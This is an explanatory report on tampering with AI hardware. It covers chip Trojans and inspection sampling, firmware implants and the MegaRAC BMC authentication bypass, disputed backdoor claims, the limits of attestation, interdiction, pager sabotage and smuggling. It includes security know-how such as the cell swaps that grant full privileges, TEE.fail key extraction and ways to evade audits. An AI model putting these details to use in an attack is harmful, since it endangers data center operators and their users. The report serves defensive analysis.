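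The planted changes, however, were easier to spot than those a skilled attacker would choose. In every process, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells with different functions that look the same or nearly the same from the back of the chip. Most of these pairs have opposite functions. For example, one cell might output a 1 when its two inputs differ, while the other outputs a 1 when they match. The 28-nanometer chip had five pairs with identical dot patterns, the 40- and 90-nanometer chips had one each, and the 65-nanometer chip had only near matches. Sharper images of the same kind would not help tell apart cells with identical patterns.

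To show the danger, the team altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells at 28 nanometers, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as having full privileges. A program could then read secret keys or bypass the checks that run when a machine starts. The team never manufactured the altered processor. The change would become obvious as soon as a program succeeded in doing something forbidden. Keeping the change inactive until a trigger occurred would take many more swaps, giving inspectors more to find.

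As a defense, designers can identify the lookalike cells in a foundry's library once and then avoid using them. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometer design increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. This defense protects only new designs, and it does not help against a foundry that changes the chemistry of individual transistors without changing their shapes. Some microscopes can detect such changes, but scanning a whole chip that way would be expensive and difficult. Dorschel and colleagues also recommend digital protection for design files in transit to the foundry, strict access controls, and a log of every change.

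Leading AI chips use processes several generations newer than 28 nanometers, which entered mass production in 2011. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. They had only one 28-nanometer library to study, so this is an informed guess. Nobody appears to have published a comparable search of an entire leading AI processor.

X-rays may eventually allow inspectors to examine newer chips without destroying them. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how Swiss and American researchers made three-dimensional images of a modern chip in 2024, with details as small as 4 nanometers. USC Viterbi School of Engineering's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* presents the technique as a way to check that nobody has altered a chip. But the team imaged a piece less than 5 micrometers across, which they had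 cut out of the chip. A large AI processor covers about 800 square millimeters, enough for tens of millions of such pieces.

A related method works on flat chips without cutting out a piece. The same Swiss institute used it on a 16-nanometer chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometers. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* reports that researchers have since imaged AMD processors made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process. The method's resolution is still four or five times lower than that of a leading type of electron microscope. Both methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues note that synchrotrons are hard to get access to and could not be installed in a chip factory, while ordinary X-ray scanners cannot fully map a modern chip. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining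 a suspicious spot than to screening deliveries.

### How many chips must an inspector open?

The number of chips that must be inspected depends on how many the attacker altered. AI processors are so large that a mask usually holds only one copy of the design. Changing that mask alters every chip made with it, so imaging one chip well from each set of masks can reveal the change. A mask for a much smaller chip may hold dozens of copies, and an attacker could alter just one of them, so inspectors might need to image many chips to find the change.

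An attacker who wants to alter only a few AI processors could print some wafers with a different mask or swap bare chips at the packaging plant. An inspector would then detect the tampering only by happening to pick an altered chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with "cut and choose", in which the maker delivers the whole batch before the inspector picks chips at random to destroy. Otherwise, a maker that knew which chips the inspector would open could make sure that those were clean.

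If a share *p* of a large batch is altered and the inspector opens *n* random chips, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 1 percent altered and 100 samples, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

| Share of chips altered | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
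| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | About 300,000 |

These figures assume that imaging always exposes a Trojan. If it did so only half the time, testing 100 chips from a batch with 1 percent altered would find a Trojan 39 percent of the time instead of 63 percent. Destroying 100 accelerators for imaging would also cost $3 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each, plus the cost of the microscope work. A company spending billions on a data center could afford that, but destroying 300,000 would cost $9 billion.

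Where the sample comes from can matter as much as its size. Suppose an attacker alters one wafer, which holds about 60 large processors, out of a production run of a million processors. If the foundry's customer opens 100 random chips from the whole run, it has a 0.6 percent chance of finding an altered one. But if the attacker sends all 60 to one buyer in an order of 10,000, and that buyer opens 100 random chips from the order, the chance rises to about 45 percent. A buyer with reason to think it is a target should therefore have chips from its own deliveries inspected.

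Few buyers could do this alone, because they don't have the design files to compare with the images. Only the chip's designer, or someone the designer trusts with the files, can make the full comparison. Even then, a Trojan that came from a licensed block, a design tool or a dishonest engineer would appear in both the files and the chip, so the comparison would not reveal it.

Many attackers will have easier options than altering a chip. Changing a mask requires rare access, long preparation and a correct guess about how customers will use the chip. Someone who can load altered firmware onto a server gets much of the same control and can change the attack later.

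## Could servers and their firmware be altered, and has it happened?

An attacker with access to a server can rewrite its firmware in minutes, and many of the server's components have firmware to target. The BMC, accelerators, network adapters and storage controllers each run their own, and the main processor starts up with UEFI, the firmware that prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centers face.

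Firmware is an attractive target because most security software runs inside the operating system, above the firmware, and cannot inspect it. Firmware also has high privileges, so an altered version can switch off protections that the operating system depends on. UEFI firmware is stored in a small memory chip on the main board, so wiping every disk in the server does not affect it.

Attackers have altered firmware on real machines. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malicious code that a Russian hacking group had written into the UEFI memory of a victim's computer. In 2021 the Iranian company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the BMC firmware of HPE servers. It repeatedly wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while reporting that the updates had succeeded. Both implants worked, but nothing public suggests that either was installed before the owner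 received the machine, so they are not evidence of tampering in the supply chain.

### The MegaRAC flaw

Many server makers buy their BMC software from one American company, AMI. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMC products are in millions of devices, from makers including Dell, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA. A mistake at AMI can therefore affect buyers who think they have several independent suppliers.

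In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed such a mistake in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, was in the part that handles Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. The BMC could skip the login for requests from its own server, but it identified those requests by a label that the sender could write. An outsider could forge the label and get in without a password.

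According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, the intruder could then create an administrator account, install altered firmware, damage parts with excess voltage or force the server to restart endlessly. The intruder could also use one BMC to send commands to others on the same management network. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

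The company confirmed the flaw on two server models, including the HPE Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA accelerators. It also found the flaw in an ASRock Rack device by reading the code, but did not test a machine. An internet search found roughly 1,000 exposed systems that might have this flaw or an earlier one. That is a tiny share of the machines that run AMI's software, because careful operators keep BMCs off the public internet. The flaw still mattered to those operators, since an intruder already on their management network could exploit it.

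CISA (2025) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on June 25, which means it had evidence of real attacks. The catalog entry, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, gave federal agencies until July 16 to act. The flaw was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice does not identify the attackers or their victims, so it does not show whether any of the victims was an AI data center.

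Fixes for BMC software are slow to reach servers. AMI sends a patch to the server makers, each maker builds it into its own update, and operators have to take machines offline to install it. Eclypsium adds that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, so a buyer may unpack a vulnerable server months after AMI has fixed the problem.

The MegaRAC flaw was probably an accident. It closely resembles one that Eclypsium reported in 2023, and an incomplete repair of the old flaw may have caused the new one. But a clever saboteur would make a planted flaw look like a mistake, so the code alone rarely shows whether a flaw was deliberate. Investigators would also want to know who wrote the faulty line, who approved it and what else its author changed.

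If the flaw was an accident, the buyer can install the patch and carry on, but if someone planted it, the buyer also has to doubt everything else that person or company supplied.

Accidental flaws can also make tampering easier, because anyone who handles a server before its user does could exploit them to load altered firmware. Some cloud companies rent whole physical machines to one customer after another, and in 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated that one customer could leave malicious BMC firmware behind for the next. Eclypsium sells tools that check firmware, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks, but CISA's listing independently supports its main warning.

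### Did Chinese agents put spy chips on Supermicro boards?

The best-known claim of server tampering involves an added chip rather than altered firmware. *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, concerned servers that the Californian company Supermicro had assembled for Elemental, a video company. Amazon was considering buying Elemental in 2015 and had a security firm in Canada test the servers. According to the article, the testers found a microchip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, that was not in the board's design. The article said US investigators then concluded that such chips opened a hidden way into any network containing the altered machines, and that someone had inserted them at subcontractors' factories in China. It also reported that Apple had found malicious chips.

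The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was under no gag order. It guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a laboratory. Amazon and Supermicro also denied the story. Fortune (2018) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security had "no reason to doubt" the companies and that Britain's cyber security agency also backed them. A detailed public lie would have exposed Apple and Amazon to shareholder lawsuits, although companies do sometimes hide breaches.

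Supermicro then hired an outside firm to examine its boards. SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that the firm tested the type of board shown in Bloomberg's story and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no spy chips. Supermicro paid for the audit and did not name the auditor. Testing samples also cannot rule out chips on a small number of targeted boards.

In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second story, which presented the first as part of a longer chain of events. It did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing. According to Data Center Dynamics, the theory is that the Chinese government infiltrated Supermicro or one of its manufacturing partners. Supermicro rejected the new story and quoted the National Security Agency, which could not confirm that the incident had happened. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, criticized the second story's heavy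 use of anonymous and secondhand sources, noted that Bloomberg had never retracted the original, and asked why no spy chip had appeared in public.

Such an attack is technically possible. In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson presented a proof-of-concept implant that changes a BMC's firmware as it travels from the memory chip to the controller. He took no position on whether anyone had done this to Supermicro.

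The strongest reason to doubt Bloomberg's account is that no one has publicly produced an altered board. An intruder can erase malicious software, but a chip soldered to a board stays there for its owner to photograph and X-ray. Supermicro had hundreds of customers, and many of them had good reason to inspect their boards after October 2018. Investigators could have kept a few altered boards secret, so a smaller incident remains possible, but the large operation Bloomberg described probably did not happen.

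### Does NVIDIA's H20 have a backdoor?

China's complaint about the H20 accelerator concerned its manufacturer, NVIDIA, which designed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's security risks. According to Fortune (2025), the concern was that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely.

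The regulator published no technical evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives its notice in English. The notice cites calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and statements by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology is mature. Even if both points are true, they do not show that the H20 has tracking or remote shutdown features. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the regulator had not opened a formal review.

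NVIDIA denied the allegation outright, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a secret control would be "a gift to hackers" and would destroy trust in American technology. NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check because much of the chip's design and firmware is secret. But the same interest gives it a strong reason not to build a backdoor, since it could lose customers everywhere if one were confirmed.

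In August, Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), an article from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, explained how a backdoor might work. A circuit in the power system could shut the chip down after 500 hours of use. Start-up firmware could check the chip's location before letting it run. An update to NVIDIA's CUDA software could include a command that activates a hidden function. The article did not report finding any of these in an H20.

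Its most persuasive point is about updates. Customers regularly install new code from NVIDIA, so the company would not need a secret circuit to gain some control over their machines. But this is true of any supplier whose updates customers install, and it isn't evidence that NVIDIA has abused its position.

The allegation had consequences even without proof. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using H20 chips, especially for government or national security work. Within weeks, NVIDIA told some suppliers to suspend H20 production work, according to Liu's *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases*.

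Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, suggest several motives besides security. Officials may have wanted to steer buyers toward Huawei's chips, push NVIDIA to lower its prices or avoid treating renewed H20 sales as an American concession in trade talks. Schneider and Zhang also think the security agencies had reason to be suspicious, because Reuters reported in August of that year that US officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI hardware. However, hiding a tracker in a shipment is a form of interdiction and does not implicate NVIDIA's design.

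### Counterfeit and grey-market parts

The evidence for counterfeit hardware is much stronger. Eclypsium describes cases from the 2000s and 2010s in which unauthorized resellers sold fake Cisco routers, some with modified firmware, to customers that included US government agencies. Most counterfeiters want money rather than secrets. When the Finnish company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco switches in 2020, it found changes that bypassed Cisco's authenticity checks but no backdoor. A fake may still miss security updates, and whoever altered its firmware could also have added something more harmful.

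Grey-market resellers trade genuine products without the maker's authorization. Someone who buys a used accelerator from them does not know who had it before or what they loaded onto it, even if it is genuine. Shortages push buyers toward such sellers. During the memory shortage of early 2026, scammers relabeled other hardware as the latest graphics cards. Eclypsium also quotes a US military estimate that 15 percent of spare and replacement parts are counterfeit, but that estimate comes from a 2019 report and is weak evidence about new AI servers.

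### How a server proves what firmware it is running

The main technical defense against altered firmware is to measure it every time the machine starts. Details vary between products, but the usual sequence is this:

1. When the power comes on, the root of trust runs first, using code that the maker built permanently into the chip.
2. Before the next piece of firmware runs, the root of trust measures it by computing its hash.
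3. That firmware then measures the piece after it, and so on until the operating system starts.
4. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine signs its measurements and the number with a private key that should never leave the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and checks the random number to make sure that nobody is replaying an old report.
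6. The verifier compares the measurements with known good values, usually from the maker. If they match, it can release a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. If not, the operator can isolate the machine.

Many devices combine their measurements into a running value:

New value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of firmware)

Suppose someone has altered the third of five pieces. The second piece records the altered piece's hash before running it. The malicious code cannot then remove that entry, because later steps can only add to the running value. To reach the expected final value, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which no known computer can do.

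Many machines also use secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks an approved signature, because measurement alone does not stop bad firmware from running. Secure boot protects a machine even without an outside verifier. Operators can use attestation to check thousands of machines remotely.

### Caliptra and NVIDIA's attestation service

In most chips, the design of the root of trust is a trade secret. Caliptra is an open-source alternative that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs. Caliptra is a block of circuitry, with its own firmware, that a chipmaker can build into a processor, accelerator or network chip. It takes the first measurements and protects the device's keys. The first full version appeared in 2024, and the second generation added signatures designed to resist quantum computers.

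Outside experts can search Caliptra's published design for mistakes and backdoors. A buyer still has to trust that the chipmaker built that design unchanged, and checking this means examining the finished chip, which has the same difficulties as finding a hardware Trojan. Caliptra will also take time to spread, and many machines running in 2026 have older, proprietary roots of trust.

NVIDIA has built attestation into its data center GPUs since the H100, which it announced in 2022. Each GPU has its own key, which NVIDIA certifies. Cybersecurity News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) describes two online services, one that verifies reports from GPUs and one that supplies the reference measurements. The checklist, which also promotes Eclypsium's products, advises operators to require a successful check before any work starts and to repeat it whenever a machine passes to a new customer.

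Some of NVIDIA's protections work only with particular combinations of hardware and software. Protected PCIe, a mode that secures a server's eight GPUs together, needs H100 or H200 chips, a main processor with suitable isolation features from AMD or Intel, and recent enough drivers and firmware. A GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the operator needs separate evidence about the BMC, the network adapters and the other devices. A cheap part may have no root of trust.

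An attacker may also try to reinstall an old firmware version that has a genuine signature and a well-known flaw. For one of its security modes, NVIDIA does not support returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier after an upgrade to 1.8.0. Such limits stop attackers from reintroducing old flaws, but they also leave operators with fewer options when a new release has a fault. Version 1.6.0, for example, had a bug that could make a GPU disconnect from its server during start-up.

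### What attestation cannot see

A successful check shows that a machine is running firmware that the verifier approves. It does not show that the firmware is harmless.

| Situation | Likely result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone loads altered firmware, and the machine measures it | Mismatch |
| A counterfeit accelerator has no genuine key | No valid signature |
| Genuine firmware has an undiscovered flaw | Match |
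| The maker put a backdoor in its own signed firmware | Match |
| A chip contains a dormant hardware Trojan | Match |
| Someone has added a passive part that only listens | Match |

Before March 2025, the flawed version of MegaRAC was the approved one, so a server running it would have passed attestation. Attestation helped against the flaw only after Eclypsium disclosed it, when verifiers could remove the old version from their lists of approved versions and find the machines that still ran it.

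Attestation also could not have settled the H20 dispute, because NVIDIA designs the chip, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values that the firmware is checked against. If NVIDIA had hidden a shutdown command in its official firmware, the measurements would still have matched. A skeptical buyer would need to inspect the source code, compile it independently and confirm that the result matches what the chip runs.

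Open-source firmware makes that kind of inspection easier. OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to MegaRAC, runs on NVIDIA's DGX B200 servers. Published code can still contain mistakes, and NVIDIA has patched two flaws in the start-up software that OpenBMC uses.

Attestation cannot detect a passive part, such as a wire or connector that copies signals, because it measures code and the part contains none. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack of this type, which they named TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted traffic. They used patterns in the traffic to recover secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including a key for signing attestation reports. With such keys, an attacker could convince a customer that its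 AI work was running on protected NVIDIA GPUs when it was not.

The attack requires physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD exclude from the threats these protections cover. An operator can limit that access inside its own building with locks, cameras and guards, but it has much less control over who handles the server between the factory and the data center.

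## What can happen to AI hardware in transit?

Between the factory and the data center, an AI server passes through the hands of many people whom neither its maker nor its buyer employs. A server built in Mexico for an American data center usually crosses the border by truck, and one built in Taiwan often goes by air. Either may then stop at an integrator, a company that mounts servers in racks, adds cables and network switches, and tests the result. Routes differ, but these are the usual stops:

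| Stop | What the server waits for | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly plant's loading dock | A truck, or the rest of the order | Plant workers and drivers |
| Freight company's warehouse or airport cargo terminal | Space on a flight, or paperwork | Cargo handlers |
| Customs warehouse | Clearance or inspection | Officials and warehouse staff |
| Integrator | Other parts, then testing | Technicians, who have to open it |
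| Storage near the data center | Floor space, power or cooling | Guards, drivers and contractors |
| Data center's loading dock | Installation | Installers and delivery crews |

At most of these stops, the server can sit overnight or longer with nobody from the maker or buyer present, which is long enough for someone to alter its firmware. The integrator is an especially good place to do this because technicians there have a legitimate reason to break the seals and switch the machine on. The server may wait longest in storage near the site if the building is not ready.

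*Building the future of AI with AI hardware security* (Ryan, 2026) says that many losses happen while cargo is waiting rather than moving. It also describes thieves who use a stolen company identity to collect shipments in real trucks. Ryan gives no figures, and his employer sells freight tracking, but a spy could exploit the same weakness. A buyer would notice if a server never arrived, but if an impostor opened it and delivered it a day late, the buyer might attribute the delay to traffic.

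### How US intelligence intercepted network equipment

The best-documented case of interdiction involves the US National Security Agency (NSA). In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from June 2010, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In it, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to foreign targets. They took the packages to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants, repacked the devices and sent them on. A photograph showed staff carefully opening a box with a Cisco label.

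The document also described a successful operation in which an implant connected to the NSA's hidden servers months after delivery and gave the agency access to the surrounding network. A fuller version of the document, published in 2015, identified the buyer as Syria's state telecom company. The NSA had expected to reach part of the country's internet backbone and found that the mobile phone network used the same equipment.

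This is strong evidence because it comes from the organization that did the tampering. It shows that a capable state can open a sealed product, alter it and deliver it without the buyer noticing for months. Nothing in the document suggests that Cisco helped. The targets were network devices from before the AI boom, but AI servers are shipped in much the same way and contain more components with firmware that an attacker could alter.

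### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. According to Nation Thailand's version of the report, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), five other people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Supermicro that contained NVIDIA and AMD chips.

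The trackers were usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. The larger devices could be the size of a smartphone. The people in the server trade did not know who had installed the trackers or where along the route. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had used them on chips, or when they had started.

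US agents have tracked controlled exports for decades. Reuters cited a 1985 case in which customs officers with a warrant intercepted a Hughes Aircraft shipment at a Houston airport and installed a tracker. The Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau is typically involved in tracking AI servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such program, and NVIDIA said it does not install secret trackers in its products.

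Smugglers knew to look for trackers. Two people who resold restricted chips to China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for them. Another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro machines. In a court case that month, an affidavit quoted one alleged smuggler telling another to search some servers carefully for a tracker. These searches would find a phone-sized device with a battery and a radio, but they would be much less likely to find altered firmware, which adds nothing physical to the server.

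No public case shows that anyone has altered an AI server in transit for spying or sabotage. The closest case is the trackers secretly placed inside AI servers, but the sources described them as tools for following cargo, not for reading data or damaging machines. The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because the NSA's interdictions became public through a leak about four years after the agency had written about them, and an owner who never looks inside a server would not find any tampering to report.

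### The exploding pagers

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded at almost the same moment. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Together the attacks killed more than 30 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

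Israeli agents controlled the production of these pagers, so they didn't need to intercept them in transit. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that BAC Consulting, a small firm in Budapest, had made them under license. The *New York Times* reported that BAC was an Israeli front company. Hungary's government said the firm had no factory in the country.

Reuters later reported that the bomb makers had put a thin sheet of plastic explosive between the two cells of each pager's battery, with a strip of flammable material to set it off in place of a normal metal detonator. They also created web pages for the fake battery so that it would look like an ordinary product to a buyer who searched for it. Hezbollah passed some of the pagers through airport scanners, which raised no alarm. The group noticed that the batteries ran down quickly but kept handing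 the pagers out, some only hours before the attack.

Checks on arrival are poor protection against a dishonest manufacturer. The seals on Hezbollah's pagers would have been intact, and every pager would have matched the others. Hezbollah's best chance of avoiding the attack was to investigate the seller before ordering, or to cut open a battery and analyze its contents.

A large AI company is a harder target for this trick because it buys its servers from manufacturers it has dealt with for years, though it might be less careful about a new vendor of cables or power supplies. Buyers who have to hide their purchases are more exposed. Hezbollah, which was under sanctions, relied on intermediaries it could not easily check, as do buyers of smuggled AI servers.

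### What smuggling does to the chain of custody

AI chips often reach their users through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Each sale gives someone a chance to divert them, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). By one estimate, smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise warns that such estimates are very uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

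The most detailed public account of diversion comes from a prosecution in New York. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user. Many went from American assembly plants to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

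The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. To satisfy auditors, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space for its purchases.

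Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro is not a defendant and has said that its current leaders did not know of the scheme. The claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations, but Sun's plea and the video make the use of dummies hard to dispute.

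The scheme was meant to evade export controls, and nobody has accused the group of altering the servers for spying, but it broke the chain of custody. Each server had a known owner and address on paper, but the real machine was in another country, and strangers had opened its packaging. A customer in China could not reliably learn who had handled it. If the machine were resold, the next buyer would have the same problem, and the serial number might lead to a dummy server in a warehouse.

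In a similar case, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer firm. They allege that he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false documents about who would use them (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

### Seals and signed parts lists

The simplest defense is a tamper-evident seal, such as a numbered bolt on a container or a label that tears or changes color when peeled. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, and it helps only if the receiver knows what an intact one looks like, checks its number against a record sent separately and refuses deliveries that don't match. Los Alamos National Laboratory's seal testers, led by Roger Johnston, found simple ways to defeat more than 200 kinds of seal, typically within minutes. Those tests are about two decades old,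 but Sun's hair dryer suggests that adhesive labels have not improved enough. Greenwald wrote that the NSA put factory seals back on the devices it had altered.

A platform certificate is harder to forge. It is a list of the parts in one particular machine, with their serial numbers, which the manufacturer signs digitally at the factory. An HBOM, by contrast, usually describes a whole product line. Dell and HPE offer such certificates for some servers, and NIST published a guide to using them in 2022. The check works like this:

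1. At the factory, software reads the identity of the processors, memory, disks, network adapters and other parts.
2. The manufacturer signs the list and ties it to a security chip on the main board, which holds a private key.
3. On arrival, the buyer verifies the manufacturer's signature and has the security chip prove that it holds the key.
4. The buyer's software reads the parts again and compares them with the signed list.

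If someone has replaced a network adapter in transit, the new adapter's serial number will not match. A dummy server with a genuine sticker would fail at the third step because it has no key. An integrator that adds parts for a good reason can issue a signed supplement listing its changes, but the buyer then has to trust the integrator too.

The software relies on what each part reports about itself. A substitute programmed with the original's serial number would pass unless the part must also prove its identity with its own key, which many cheap parts can't do. An added chip or wire that reports nothing would not appear. The certificate doesn't cover later firmware changes, so the buyer also needs attestation. If the manufacturer is the attacker, as in the pager case, it will sign a certificate for the hardware it tampered with.

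### Weighing, X-rays, routing and escorts

Weighing a delivery can reveal missing accelerators or a crude dummy, but is unlikely to reveal an implant. A server with eight accelerators, such as NVIDIA's DGX H100, weighs about 130 kilograms, so a scale accurate to one part in a thousand could be off by 130 grams. A malicious chip might weigh less than one gram.

X-rays can show an added component if the inspector has an image of an unaltered machine for comparison. Thick metal heat sinks hide much of an assembled AI server from X-rays, so the inspector may have to take boards out and scan them separately, which creates another opportunity to damage or alter them. Neither scales nor X-rays reveal a change in firmware. As with chips, checking a small random sample will probably miss the tampering if only a few machines were altered.

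Buyers can also make their shipments hard to identify. In 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company had shipped its most worried customers' equipment to addresses with no connection to them. An agency that doesn't know which box is going to its target has to alter many boxes, which costs more and raises the risk of discovery. A buyer can get a similar benefit by choosing servers at random from a distributor's stock or by picking the route at the last moment.

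This works better for a single router than for an AI cluster. Few companies order thousands of the newest accelerators at once, and trucks have to deliver them to a building that everyone can see. Anyone who can read customs forms and freight databases can also learn a lot from them. Random routing doesn't protect against someone who alters every machine at the factory, and an unfamiliar route may pass through warehouses that the buyer has never checked.

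The most direct protection is to send someone with the shipment. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and counted every sealed crate. The wages are a small cost for a shipment worth tens of millions of dollars, but escorting is expensive for a data center that receives many shipments. A smuggler or spy could also bribe the escort, though using two escorts from different companies would make this harder. An escort usually cannot stay with the cargo inside an aircraft or a customs warehouse. Ryan recommends the cheaper step of confirming the broker, carrier, driver, vehicle and location separately before releasing each load.

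### Should chips verify their own location?

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way for exporters to check whether their AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic on-site audits as well as technical methods (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

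Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Supermicro case supports this objection because the group allegedly set up its dummies before a planned inspection.

The main technical method is a ping, a short message that a trusted server sends to a chip. The chip signs its reply with its private key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

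Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Singapore replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another machine near the server.

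A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. The method is also weak near borders, because a circle of 500 kilometers around Hanoi includes part of southern China. Chips that stay offline can't reply, although the missing reply would give investigators a reason to visit.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that verifying location with software alone looks feasible and fairly cheap. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of method and found that only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings still have serious limitations and that inspections are useful for following up leads.

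In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says staff at NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is based on conversations, with nothing in writing. NVIDIA already offers customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country their chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

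Critics also doubt that location is the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping can't distinguish between the two.

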